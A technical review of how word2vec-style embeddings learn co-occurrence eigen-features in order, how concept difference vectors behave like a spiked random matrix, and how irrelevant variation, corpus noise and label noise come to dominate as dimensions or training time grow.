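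With ordinary initial weights and closely spaced eigenvalues, the equivalence is only approximate. For eigenvalues 1 and 0.9 with q₀ = 0.0001, the half-way times are 9.2 and 10.1, but each rise takes more than 4 time units, so the two eigen-features grow together. For the first to reach 90% before the second passes 10%, q₀ would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Larger groups of eigen-features also overlap. At t = 69, when an eigen-feature with eigenvalue 0.1 is half grown, all those with eigenvalues between 0.061 and 0.136 are between 10% and 90% of their final values. If the k-th eigenvalue were 10/k, an invented but not unreasonable spectrum, that range would include 90 eigen-features (author's calculations). A model whose training stops at this point resembles a smaller one whose last columns fade out gradually.

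Dimension is also an uneven measure of training time. In the table above, the step from one dimension to two takes 8 time units, and the step from two to three takes 60.

Karkada and colleagues rely on this equivalence throughout their study of difference vectors. They compute one large embedding matrix from M* and delete columns from the end to get the smaller models. Their claims about what happens "later in training" come from comparing larger d with smaller d, not from tracking difference vectors across training checkpoints. How well these claims describe concept directions in real training therefore depends on how closely word2vec follows the theory.

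Other researchers use the same ordering without reference to time. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) applies it to WordNet, which arranges word meanings in a tree from general to specific. The paper assumes that the distance between two words in the tree governs how often they occur together. It treats d as the number of positive eigen-features that the embeddings retain, and increasing d adds finer features.

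### Tests on Wikipedia

To test the theory, Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and the solvable model on their 2-billion-word corpus of 1.58 million Wikipedia articles, with 200 dimensions and the 10,000 most frequent words. They also computed the best rank-200 factorization of M* without training, which takes about ten minutes on an ordinary graphics card.

They compared these embeddings with two older methods based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ). Levy and Goldberg had proved in 2014 that word2vec's inner products would converge to the PMI if the number of dimensions were unlimited. For most word pairs, PMI and M* are nearly equal. A pair that occurs twice as often as chance predicts has a PMI of 0.69 and an M* entry of 0.67. But for a pair that occurs a hundred times less often than chance predicts, the values are −4.61 and −1.96, and for a pair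 that never occurs they are minus infinity and −2 (author's calculations). The other method, positive PMI, replaces negative values with zero.

The first column of scores gives the percentage of correct answers on the Google analogy test. The other two give the rank correlation between the inner products of word pairs and human judgements of how similar the words are.

| Embeddings | Google analogies | MEN similarity test | WordSim353 similarity test |
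|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Solvable model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Direct factorization of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorization of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorization of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The solvable model comes within three points of word2vec on analogies. PMI scores low because a least-squares fit uses most of its 200 dimensions on the huge negative values of pairs that rarely occur together, whereas the entries of M* never go below −2. Positive PMI removes those values and does about as well as word2vec on word similarity, so the similarity tests alone would not have been enough to tell which matrix word2vec factorizes. The analogy test distinguishes the candidate matrices more clearly. Its scores cover only questions about common words, since just 53% of the analogy pairs fall within the vocabulary, and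 the scoring rule excludes the question's three words as answers.

Benchmark scores could agree even if the embeddings differed, so comparing eigen-features is a stricter test. The leading eigen-features of word2vec closely match those of the solvable model, and match those of positive PMI less closely. The eleventh eigen-feature of word2vec lies near "combat", "enemy" and "naval", the twelfth near "skills" and "studying", and the thirteenth near "Britain", "Welsh" and "Australian". Their counterparts in the solvable model are the tenth, eleventh and twelfth. By the hundredth eigen-feature, the nearest words no longer suggest a topic in either model.

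To test whether the theory also predicts when each eigen-feature appears, Karkada and colleagues tracked the singular values of the embedding matrix during training, once with word2vec's usual initial weights and once with smaller ones. The solvable model followed the predicted sigmoids closely, even though training used small batches, finite steps and, in one case, initial weights far from vanishing. Word2vec showed a similar sequence, but its singular vectors mixed mildly over time, so an eigen-feature that has already appeared can still change direction somewhat.

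To find which approximation produces the clean steps, they ran ablations that relaxed the approximations, using a different corpus and different settings. They attribute the separate steps to holding the weighting Gᵢⱼ constant. When Gᵢⱼ varies, the factorization weights errors on some word pairs more than others, and the eigen-features no longer grow independently. One-at-a-time learning therefore follows from the equations in the solvable model but is an observed approximation in word2vec itself.

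The theory also assumes tied weights, meaning that both words of a pair use the same embedding matrix. Standard word2vec trains two matrices, one for the central word and one for its neighbours. The product of two different matrices can have negative eigenvalues, so untied training could also learn eigen-features of M* with large negative eigenvalues, which the tied model cannot represent (author's argument). The study did not compare its embeddings with GloVe's or test models of the size now in use.

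*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) summarizes one explanation for why the leading eigenvectors of M* solve analogies so well. If a few nearly independent properties with discrete values, such as gender or number, govern which words occur together, then M* has a regular product structure, and adding and subtracting word vectors completes the analogy.

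### Ordered learning in next-token prediction

Modern language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the tokens before it. M* has one entry for every pair of words, but the corresponding target for a window of L tokens has one entry for every possible sequence of L tokens. No one has solved the training dynamics for this larger target, so current knowledge comes from simplified models and measurements.

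The closest counterpart to the word2vec result is in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (2025). They build a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context in the training text. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 otherwise, and they subtract the mean from each column. Unlike M*, which records how often words occur together, this matrix records only whether a word ever follows a context. They train the context vectors as free parameters instead of computing them with a network. With a squared-error loss and small initial weights, the singular directions of the matrix then appear in decreasing order of singular value σₖ, the k-th at a time proportional to 1/σₖ.

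Language models instead use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Under this loss the singular directions influence one another, and Zhao and Thrampoulidis have no formula for their growth. In their simulations, the singular values that end up largest also start growing first. But they never level off, so the argument that a model whose training is stopped early is equivalent to a fully trained smaller model does not carry over directly (author's argument).

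Their theory also assumes that the number of dimensions d is at least the vocabulary size V, but real language models have far fewer dimensions. They hypothesize that a smaller model learns the d largest singular directions, and a preliminary experiment with squared error on synthetic data supports this. *Training Dynamics of Large State-Transition Models* (2026) proves a result for small d under cross-entropy in the simplest case, where the context is a single token. If the true transition probabilities have a suitable low-rank structure, training from random weights achieves nearly all of the possible gain in prediction, with a shortfall of order V/d². The shortfall is small when d is large compared with √V, a much weaker requirement than d ≥ V. The result doesn't address the order of learning.

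Small networks seem to learn broad distinctions first. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is ...". After 20 passes through the data it separated animals from plants, and between 40 and 200 passes it learned narrower classes such as things that live in water. But broad classes also account for more of the data, and frequency alone can produce this order. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also trained an image classifier on two classes with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. It learned to tell the large classes apart first and the small ones last.

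Studies of larger language models report a similar progression from simple to complex statistics. According to *Position* (2026), a review that argues for more research on training dynamics, the predictions of language models match single-word frequencies very early, and a part of the network that predicts from the previous word alone also forms early. *Position* cautions that models may simply favour the most frequent patterns in the data, which happen to be simple. *Context Staircase* (2026) finds a comparable order in the token embeddings of a language model that starts from small weights. At first the similarity between two embeddings mainly reflects which tokens tend to come next, and statistics that involve more of the context appear later.

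*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the unembedding matrix in Pythia, a family of openly published language models with saved checkpoints. This matrix has one row per token and converts the model's internal vector into a score for each possible next token. The study found that much of the matrix's reorganization happens between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In the same period, simple classifiers become able to identify broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, from its rows. This fits the idea that models learn broad distinctions early, but the study did not compare the order of learning with the eigenvalues of any co-occurrence matrix.

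He and colleagues decomposed the rows into a large set of directions and tracked the strength of each across 32 checkpoints. They classed some directions as appearing early and then decaying. The solvable model has no counterpart to this decay, because in the equations of Karkada and colleagues an eigen-feature that has reached its eigenvalue stays there. The two findings may be compatible, because He and colleagues rescale the whole matrix at every checkpoint, so a direction can appear to decay merely because the others are growing.

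## What did the spiked model find in real word embeddings?

Karkada and colleagues found that the difference vectors of real word pairs behave much like a spiked random matrix. In every category they plotted, the spectrum consists of a bulk that a Marchenko-Pastur curve fits well and one outlier above it. The outlier comes almost entirely from the average difference vector. It becomes more prominent and then less so as the number of dimensions increases, but part of this rise and fall comes from how they measure prominence and would also occur in pure noise.

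### The word pairs and their spectrum

The word pairs come from the Google analogy test, which groups its questions by word relation, such as country and nationality, male and female, or adjective and adverb. Each category supplies about 30 usable pairs. For each category and each number of dimensions d, Karkada and colleagues stacked the difference vectors into R and computed the eigenvalues of G = RRᵀ. They kept the vectors at their original lengths, but rescaling them did not qualitatively change the results.

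A Marchenko-Pastur curve is determined by a noise variance σ² and a ratio γ = N/d. To estimate σ², they subtracted the average difference vector from every row of R and took the variance of the remaining entries. Since N and d are known, this should have fixed the curve. They then adjusted γ by hand until the curve fitted, because the real eigenvalues spread over a wider range than the original curve allowed. The fitted γ gives an effective dimension d_eff = N/γ, the number of dimensions in which noise with equal variance in every direction would produce a bulk of that width.

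The table gives their values for verb pairs such as "went" and "going". The last two columns give the edges of the bulk relative to its mean, calculated here for N = 30.

| d | Effective dimension | Bulk expected from d | Bulk of the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 63.9 | 0.27 to 2.20 | 0.10 to 2.84 |
| 256 | 76.9 | 0.43 to 1.80 | 0.14 to 2.64 |
| 512 | 84.4 | 0.57 to 1.54 | 0.16 to 2.55 |
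| 1,024 | 90.9 | 0.69 to 1.37 | 0.18 to 2.48 |

The effective dimension grows by only 42% when d grows eightfold. In the other categories plotted, all with d = 256, the effective dimension is 50.4 for male and female words, 52.8 for plurals, 83.4 for comparatives and 98.4 for adverbs.

Karkada and colleagues suspect that the effective dimension is low because the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. A short calculation supports them. If the noise is independent and has variance vₖ in dimension k, the variance of the noise eigenvalues divided by their squared mean is about N·Σvₖ²/(Σvₖ)². For the Marchenko-Pastur law the same quantity is N/d. Equating the two gives

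d_eff = (Σvₖ)² / Σvₖ²

This expression is called the participation ratio. It equals d when all variances are equal and is smaller otherwise. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) uses it to measure how widely a model spreads different speakers' voices over its embedding space.

Column k of the embedding matrix has length √λₖ, so noise in the later columns is probably weaker. If its variance fell as 1/k, the participation ratio would rise from 18 at d = 128 to 34 at d = 1,024 (author's calculation). The measured values also grow slowly, but they are higher, so the real noise must be spread more evenly across the columns. One could test the explanation properly by computing the participation ratio from the column variances of R, after subtracting the average, and comparing it with the fitted d_eff.

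The fit is only moderately strong evidence for the Marchenko-Pastur law. Each histogram contains about 30 eigenvalues, and a curve whose width can be adjusted by eye will fit many skewed, single-peaked distributions. The evidence for a bulk and one clear outlier is stronger, because the outlier appears in every category and at every size shown.

### The outlier is the average difference vector

To find out what produces the outlier, Karkada and colleagues computed the ratio

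1ᵀG1 / (N·λmax),

where 1 is a column of N ones and λmax is the largest eigenvalue of G. The numerator is N² times the squared length of the average difference vector. The ratio cannot exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if all pairs contribute equally to the outlier. It was above 0.9 in every category of the benchmark.

Pure noise would give a much lower value. With 30 pairs and an effective dimension of 77, the ratio would be about 0.38. In the spiked model with a shared difference m, the ratio simplifies to

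|m|² / (|m|² + σ²)

once the outlier has left the bulk. A ratio above 0.9 therefore means that |m|² is more than 9σ², whereas the BBP threshold for these numbers is only 1.6σ². At |m|² = 9σ², the top singular vector has an overlap of 0.75 with the concept direction and the average of the rows has an overlap of 0.78, so knowing the order of the words in each pair hardly matters (author's calculations).

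Individual pairs align with the concept direction much less closely than their average does. At the same signal strength, the shared difference has length 3σ, but a typical noise vector has length 8.8σ. The difference vector of a single pair would have a cosine of only 0.32 with the concept direction and about 0.10 with the difference vector of another pair (author's calculations). The equation "king" − "queen" ≈ "man" − "woman" describes such vectors poorly, even though their average estimates the gender direction well.

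The outlier also depends less on correct pairing than one might expect. The average difference between paired words equals the difference between the male and female averages, so it stays the same if "king" is paired with "woman" and "man" with "queen". A large average difference shows that the male words as a group lie apart from the female words. Correct pairing can only reduce the noise, because "king" and "queen" share topics that "king" and "woman" do not. Repeating the experiment with shuffled pairs would show how much the pairing contributes (author's argument).

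### Which eigen-features make up the verb-tense direction

Karkada and colleagues projected the average verb difference onto each of the first 100 eigen-features and squared the results. Most of the values are small, and a few stand out. One prominent eigen-feature lies closest to words including "government", "appointed" and "established". Another lies near "produced", "exports" and "sold", a third near "announced", "subsequently" and "reign", and a fourth near "languages", "early" and "later". Each plausibly distinguishes accounts of past events from other text, though none is itself a tense. The gender direction and the other categories also draw on a limited number of leading eigen-features.

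"A few" is a loose description. No squared projection in the verb plot reaches 0.1. If the average vector was scaled to length one, the four eigen-features above account for less than 40% of its squared length, and the rest is spread over many others (author's estimate). Adverbs and comparatives seem more concentrated, since their plots' scales run to 0.2.

Any set of word pairs would show some concentration on the leading eigen-features, because the leading columns of the embedding matrix are longer. With the invented spectrum λₖ = 10/k and 200 dimensions, the first eigen-feature would hold on average 17% of the squared length of differences between unrelated words, and the first five would hold 39% (author's calculation). The informative part of the result is therefore which eigen-features stand out from their neighbours and whether their topics fit the concept.

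### The signal-to-noise ratio

Karkada and colleagues measure the prominence of the outlier by

SNR = λmax · rank(G) / Tr G,

where the trace Tr G is the sum of all eigenvalues. This is the largest eigenvalue divided by the mean nonzero eigenvalue. For two gender pairs with Gram eigenvalues of 18 and 2, the mean is 10 and the SNR is 1.8. If both eigenvalues were 10, it would be 1.

They plotted the SNR for five categories (nationalities, male and female words, past tenses, adverbs and antonyms) for d from about 10 to 1,000. The SNR first rises and then falls as d increases. They interpret this to mean that the early eigen-features add more of the concept than noise, while the later ones add mostly noise. Categories with a higher maximum SNR also tend to have higher analogy accuracy. They call the maximum a coarse predictor, which seems right for a comparison of five categories.

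One reason for caution is that the SNR depends on the number of pairs. With r = |m|²/σ² and at least as many dimensions as pairs, the spiked model gives

SNR = (1 + 1/r)(rN + d) / (r + d)

above the threshold. For r = 9 and 77 effective dimensions, 20 pairs give an SNR of 3.3 and 40 pairs give 5.6 (author's calculation). The concept is equally strong in both cases. A fair comparison between categories would use the same number of pairs for each.

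The horizontal axis shows embedding dimension as a stand-in for training time, not training checkpoints. The models that Karkada and colleagues trained for the benchmarks had 200 dimensions, so they would never reach the part of the curve beyond d = 200, however long they trained. A larger model would reach it slowly. With eigenvalues 10/k and an initial variance of 0.0001, eigen-feature 1,000 takes almost seven times as long as eigen-feature 100 to reach half its final value (author's calculation).

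### What the SNR does in pure noise

The SNR has a rise and fall built into it. With one dimension, G has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so the SNR is exactly 1 whatever the data. It can never exceed the rank of G, which is at most the smaller of N and d. For independent noise of equal variance, the largest eigenvalue is close to σ²(√N + √d)² and the mean nonzero eigenvalue is close to σ²·max(N, d), which gives

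SNR of pure noise = (√N + √d)² / max(N, d).

This is 4 when d = N and smaller otherwise. For a matrix as small as 30 × 30, the average is closer to 3.6, because the largest eigenvalue is usually slightly below the theoretical edge. The SNR of a category of 30 word pairs with no common direction would therefore rise until d = 30 and then fall towards 1 (author's calculations).

A real signal makes this effect stronger. The table below assumes 30 pairs and a spike with fixed strength s² = 300σ². The spike reaches its full strength by d = 10, so each further dimension adds only noise. All values are the author's calculations from large-matrix formulas.

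| d | SNR of pure noise | SNR with the spike | Overlap of top singular vector with b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 0.96 |
| 30 | 4.0 | 9.1 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.15 |

Between 10 and 30 dimensions, the SNR rises from 5.7 to 9.1 because the factor rank(G) triples, even though the estimate of the concept direction gets worse. A rising SNR below d = 30 is therefore not evidence that the embeddings capture more of the concept. The evidence for that is in the projections onto eigen-features, which show that the average difference vector has components along several of them and so grows as they are added.

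The decline at large d is harder to attribute to the measure. Real noise is uneven, so the appropriate baseline uses the effective dimension instead of d. For verb tense, this baseline falls by only 13%, from 2.84 at d = 128 to 2.48 at d = 1,024. If the measured SNR falls by much more than that over the same range, the signal is weakening relative to the noise. For d above 30, dividing the measured SNR by the baseline at each d would remove most of the shape that comes from the measure itself (author's suggestion).

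Even the corrected baseline may be too easy to exceed. *semanticfa* (2026), which presents software for analysing questionnaires using embeddings of their questions, describes a similar problem. In one example, its comparison with random vectors put the threshold for the first eigenvalue at 1.23. Real embeddings easily exceed such a threshold because they are all somewhat similar to one another, which produces one very large eigenvalue. Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels whatever all words have in common, so difference vectors are less affected. But they can still share other properties, such as a difference in word frequency, so pairs of random words matched for frequency would be a stricter baseline than random numbers (author's argument).

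### Why accuracy stays high when the SNR falls

Analogy accuracy often remains high at dimensions where the SNR has dropped, even though one would expect it to fall if noise increasingly hides the concept direction.

To answer "a is to b as c is to what?", the program scales the vectors to length one and picks the word with the highest cosine to c + b − a. Karkada and colleagues also tried scaling only the candidate words, and the scores were nearly identical. A category with 30 pairs yields up to 870 questions, since any of the 30 can be the first pair and any of the other 29 can be the second.

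They then measured the average cosine between the computed point and the correct word. It drops sharply as d increases, in line with the SNR. But when they divided it by the highest cosine between the correct word and any word outside the analogy, the result stayed roughly constant at large d. All embeddings move apart as dimensions are added, so the computed point ends up further from "queen", but so do the other words near "queen", and "queen" can still be the closest word to the computed point.

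Random vectors show how large this effect can be. Among 10,000 random directions, the one nearest to a given point has a cosine of about 0.37 with it in 100 dimensions and about 0.12 in 1,000 (author's calculation). A correct answer with a cosine of 0.3 would usually rank below at least one random vector in 100 dimensions, but well above all of them in 1,000. The effect is smaller for real words because they cluster by topic and their effective dimension grows slowly, so the cosine of the nearest wrong answer falls less as dimensions are added.

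The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A wrong word is chosen when it lies closer to the computed point than the correct word does, but Karkada and colleagues' divisor measures how close other words lie to the correct word. These two distances are similar when the computed point is near the correct word, but the point gets farther from that word as d grows. Counting how often the best wrong answer comes within a small margin of the right one would test the explanation directly (author's argument).

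Another reason an inaccurate direction can still work on analogy questions is that "king" is already close to "queen", because the two words share most of their contexts, and the scoring rule removes "king" from the candidates. The difference vector "woman" − "man" then only has to favour "queen" over a handful of other royal words. A direction with a cosine of 0.32 to the true gender direction may be enough for that. Projecting gender out of the embeddings requires a more accurate direction, so the SNR is more relevant there than the benchmark score.

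### Later work on the same embeddings

No independent group seems to have repeated the Gram-matrix experiment, and the closest follow-up comes from an overlapping team. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) measured how analogy accuracy varied with dimension for 10,000 words from Wikipedia. They factorized the ratio Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ) and, separately, its logarithm, adding a small constant to keep the logarithm finite for pairs that never occur together. The logarithm gave higher accuracy, which levelled off at high dimension instead of collapsing. M* is close to this logarithm for most word pairs, so the plateau fits the observation that accuracy can hold steady as the SNR falls.

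They also worked out how independent properties would explain analogies, using a model in which each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes such as feminine or royal. The logarithm then has about as many nonzero eigenvalues as there are attributes, and analogies hold exactly. All pairs that differ only in the same attribute have the same difference vector, so G would have rank one and no bulk. If the two values of each attribute are equally common and the eigenvalues are distinct, each attribute also has its own eigen-feature. The real verb-tense direction draws on many eigen-features, so it does not fit this idealized model closely, and the bulk must come from something the model leaves out (author's comparison).

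Korchinski and colleagues also tested where the concept direction comes from. For each family of analogies, they set the entries for the pairs themselves to zero in the logarithmic matrix, as if "king" and "queen" occurred together as often as chance predicts. Accuracy barely changed. The direction must therefore come from how the two groups of words relate to the rest of the vocabulary, which agrees with the finding that the outlier is a difference between group averages. At high dimension, however, zeroing these entries introduced additional noisy eigenvectors that eventually made the analogies fail.

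Two papers from 2026 extend the theory's account of signal to other kinds of concept. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* replaces the discrete attributes with a continuous property, and derives both a linear readout of that property and robustness to noise. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* includes random fluctuation in its model of how often two words occur together, but analyzes only the average co-occurrence at each distance in the tree of meanings. It therefore predicts the expected arrangement of the word vectors, and its analysis has no noise bulk from which an outlier could emerge.

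## Why does signal dominate early and noise later?

At least four mechanisms can make a concept direction prominent early in training and less so later. Three involve noise, which can be variation between word pairs that is unrelated to the concept, sampling error in the word counts, or errors in training labels. In the fourth, the concept fades without any noise because the training objective comes to favour a different arrangement of the vectors. Only the first mechanism, unrelated variation between word pairs, has direct support from real word embeddings. The evidence for the other three comes from artificial noise, data or languages.

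### Irrelevant variation

In the Wikipedia embeddings of Karkada and colleagues, a concept's average difference vector has its largest components along a few leading eigen-features, which training learns first. Later eigen-features also lengthen the difference vectors, but mostly in ways that vary from pair to pair, so the concept's share of each difference vector falls.

An invented example shows how quickly noise can overtake signal as eigen-features are added. Thirty word pairs have a shared difference whose squared component is 1 along each of the first five eigen-features and 0 along the rest. The pairs vary around this shared difference with variance 0.5 along every eigen-feature. If energy means squared length, the first five eigen-features give a signal energy of 5 and a noise energy of 2.5. With ten eigen-features the two energies are equal, and with 100 the noise energy is ten times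 the signal energy.

The concept direction is still easy to find at that point, because the noise energy is spread over 100 directions while the signal energy lies in one. By the threshold for word pairs, the outlier remains as long as |m|²/σ², which is 10 here, exceeds √(d/30). The concept is therefore detectable up to d = 3,000, even though noise dominates from 10 eigen-features on. With 60 pairs instead of 30, the detection limit would rise to 6,000, but the point of equal energy would stay at 10 because it depends only on the signal and noise within a single difference vector (author's calculations).

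Equal noise in every eigen-feature is a pessimistic assumption, since the later columns of the embedding matrix are shorter. If the noise variance in eigen-feature k is instead 1.7/k, the signal and noise energies are again equal at ten eigen-features, but the noise energy grows only logarithmically. It reaches 8.9 at 100 eigen-features and 12.8 at 1,000, compared with 50 and 500 with equal noise. At 1,000 eigen-features, the top singular vector has an overlap of about 0.9 with the concept direction, instead of 0.15 (author's estimates). The effective dimensions that Karkada and colleagues fitted suggest that real noise lies between these two cases.

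The mechanism puts signal first for concepts that matter in much of the text, but not for every concept. If a distinction between two kinds of beetle depends on eigen-features 400 to 405, the difference vectors contain only irrelevant variation until training reaches those eigen-features, so the signal arrives late (author's argument).

The concept remains in the embeddings even when noise dominates. The shared difference keeps its full length, and deleting the later columns of a finished embedding matrix restores the earlier signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). The evidence for the mechanism is the projections onto eigen-features and the measured SNR curves, which use embedding dimension as a stand-in for training time.

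### Corpus noise

Word counts from a finite text contain sampling errors, and a large enough embedding matrix will reproduce them. Korchinski and colleagues model words as lists of yes-or-no attributes. They added random numbers to the model's co-occurrence statistics to study how large the errors can get before analogies fail.

Each combination of d binary attributes is a word, so there are 2^d words. The embedding dimension is K. The attributes affect co-occurrence independently. In the symmetric version of the model, the ratio of a word pair's frequency to its chance level, Pᵢⱼ/(PᵢPⱼ), is a product of d factors, one per attribute. An attribute of strength s contributes a factor of 1 + s if the two words have the same value and 1 − s if they differ.

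Such a product has eigen-features that belong to combinations of attributes. One is positive for words that are both royal and feminine or neither, and negative for all others. Along this eigen-feature, "king" minus "queen" points the opposite way from "man" minus "woman". It therefore lengthens every difference vector without adding to the shared gender direction, which makes it irrelevant variation even though the model has no randomness. With eight attributes of strength 0.5, gender accounts for the whole difference vector of a gender pair when the embeddings contain only the single-attribute features. Its share drops to 22% when they also contain the 28 features for pairs of attributes, and to 6% when they contain all the features (author's calculation). Korchinski and colleagues still found perfect analogy accuracy whenever K was just large enough to complete a group of features, provided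 all attributes had nearly the same strength. When the strengths varied widely, the groups mixed and accuracy fell as K grew.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute, so the combined features disappear and few nonzero eigenvalues remain. The co-occurrence target M* equals 2·tanh(x/2), where x is the logarithm of the ratio, so it is close to the logarithm for small x but keeps some combined features (author's calculation).

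Noise can be modeled by adding an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every entry of the logarithmic matrix. The eigenvector of an attribute has one value for words with the attribute and the opposite value for words without it. When the matrix multiplies this vector, the contributions of all 2^d words have the same sign, so the eigenvalue grows in proportion to the size of the vocabulary. The random numbers have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so the largest eigenvalue of the noise matrix is about 2σ·2^(d/2), which grows only as the square root of the vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary therefore makes the attributes stand out more, even if each entry is as noisy as before.

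With d = 8 there are 256 words. An attribute of strength 0.5 has an eigenvalue of 141, and the noise bulk ends at 32σ. At σ = 1, the noise in a typical entry is almost twice the attribute's effect on that entry (0.55), but the attribute's outlier eigenvalue is more than four times the edge of the bulk. An attribute of strength 0.06 would be just detectable (author's calculations). Training learns large eigenvalues first, so the strong attributes appear before the noise does.

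Each further dimension then adds a noise eigenvector. Korchinski and colleagues predict that analogies break down when the noise columns together are about as long as one attribute's column. Squared column lengths are eigenvalues, so this happens when K·σ·2^(d/2) is about 2^d, which gives

K ≈ 2^(d/2)/σ.

For d = 8, the breakdown should come near K = 16 if σ = 1 and near K = 64 if σ = 0.25. (One line of the derivation in Korchinski and colleagues' appendix leaves out square roots, but the result is the same.) The difference vectors give a similar answer. Two words that differ in one attribute of strength 0.5 have a squared distance of 2.2 along that attribute's eigen-feature. At σ = 1, each leading noise eigenvector adds about 0.2 to 0.25, so the noise equals the signal after ten of them, at K = 18 (author's calculation). Korchinski and colleagues also ran simulations with several noise levels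 and numbers of attributes. When they rescaled K by the predicted value, the accuracy curves all broke down at the same point.

The model also works when most of the vocabulary is missing. Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the words from a 12-attribute vocabulary, which removes over 97% of the matrix, and added noise with σ = 0.1. Accuracy was still excellent for K ≥ 12. The attribute eigenvalues shrink in proportion to the number of remaining words, but their order hardly changes.

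Whether corpus noise matters in real embeddings depends on the rare word pairs. For V words and a relative error of σ, the breakdown formula becomes √V/σ, or 100/σ for 10,000 words. A pair that occurs 100 times has a relative error of about 10%, and if that were typical, the breakdown would come at about 1,000 dimensions. If the typical pair occurred only four times, it would come at about 200. These figures are rough because they assume attribute strengths of order one and equal errors in every entry (author's calculation). On unaltered Wikipedia counts, the accuracy of the logarithmic matrix levelled off without the predicted breakdown, which has been shown only with artificial noise.

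*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* gives a more general bound on the effect of noise. If the noise's largest stretching factor is smaller than the gap between a group of eigenvalues and the rest, the noise tilts the group's subspace by an angle whose sine is at most that factor divided by the gap. Eigen-features with equal eigenvalues can mix freely. In a tree of organisms, for example, the split between birds and fish can mix with the split between flowers and trees, because both lie at the same level. The split between animals and plants has a larger eigenvalue and stays separate, so small errors don't change the order from coarse to fine.

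This guarantee covers the worst possible noise and is weak in practice. In the eight-attribute model with σ = 1, two attributes of strengths 0.5 and 0.6 have eigenvalues 141 and 177. The bound allows a tilt of up to 60 degrees, but with independent noise the weaker attribute's eigenvector has an overlap of 0.99 with its true direction (author's calculation). The paper compares its noise-free predictions with word2vec and with Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google. In both, the leading subspaces match the predicted ones much better than they do after the words are randomly shuffled. This supports the account of the signal but does not test whether noise dominates later.

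### Label noise in slow directions

Networks that learn from labelled examples eventually reproduce the errors in the labels. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out the timing for a linear teacher-student model. A teacher with random weights computes an output for each input, random noise corrupts the outputs, and a student trains on a fixed set of these examples by gradient flow. The inputs vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. If the student starts from zero, its squared error in a direction where the inputs have eigenvalue λ is

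S·e^(−2λt) + (E/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²,

where S is the variance of the teacher's weights and E the variance of the label noise. The term with S is the part of the teacher that the student has not yet learned, and it shrinks. The term with E is fitted noise, and it grows towards E/λ. A small λ makes learning slow, and it also makes the final error large, because the student needs a large weight to account for a label error with a weak input.

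Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio S/E is 5. In a direction with λ = 0.01, the error is 5E before training and 100E at the end, so learning this direction completely is much worse than not learning it. The error is lowest at time ln(1 + λS/E)/λ, or 4.9, when the student has learned 5% of the teacher's weight in this direction. For λ = 1, the best time is 1.8 (author's calculations). Stopping after a few time units therefore works well for both directions. Advani and Saxe found that the best stopping time for the whole network grows roughly as the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

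This model has a single output, so it has no weight matrix whose spectrum could contain an outlier. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) uses a teacher matrix with a few nonzero singular values. Noise in the teacher's outputs hides the singular values below the BBP threshold, and those above it produce outliers in the training data. The student, a linear network with a hidden layer, learns large singular values first, so it learns the outliers before the bulk. For a square matrix with a noise bulk that ends at 2, a teacher singular value of 2 appears in the data as an outlier at 2.5. A student with initial singular values of 0.001 reaches half of this outlier at time 1.6 and half of the strongest noise direction at time 1.9 (author's calculation from the paper's formula). The gap between these times is longer for stronger signals.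 At the end of training, the outlier is still at 2.5, outside the bulk.

It stays there because their inputs have the same variance in every direction. Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, combined a low-rank teacher with unequal input variances and found that the outlier can disappear again. Their student is an N × N matrix A. The targets are

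Y = θvvᵀX + Z,

where the columns of X are the inputs, v is the teacher's direction, θ is its strength and Z is the label noise. The part of A that acts on an input direction with singular value λ is, at time t,

e^(−λ²t)·(initial weights) + (1 − e^(−λ²t))·(teacher + noise/λ).

Within each direction, training scales the teacher signal and the label noise by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. But the noise is larger by a factor of 1/λ in weak directions, which the model learns later.

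In the solvable case, half of the input directions have singular value 1 and the other half have a smaller one. The table shows how strong the teacher must be for an outlier to appear at each time, when the smaller value is 0.1 and there are as many examples as input dimensions. The values were calculated for this report from the equations of Coeurdoux and colleagues.

| Time | Teacher learned in fast directions | Teacher learned in slow directions | Label noise in slow directions | Weakest teacher with an outlier |
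|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 0.5% | 0.05 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 99% | 5% | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 100% | 18% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| end | 100% | 100% | 10 | 6.6 |

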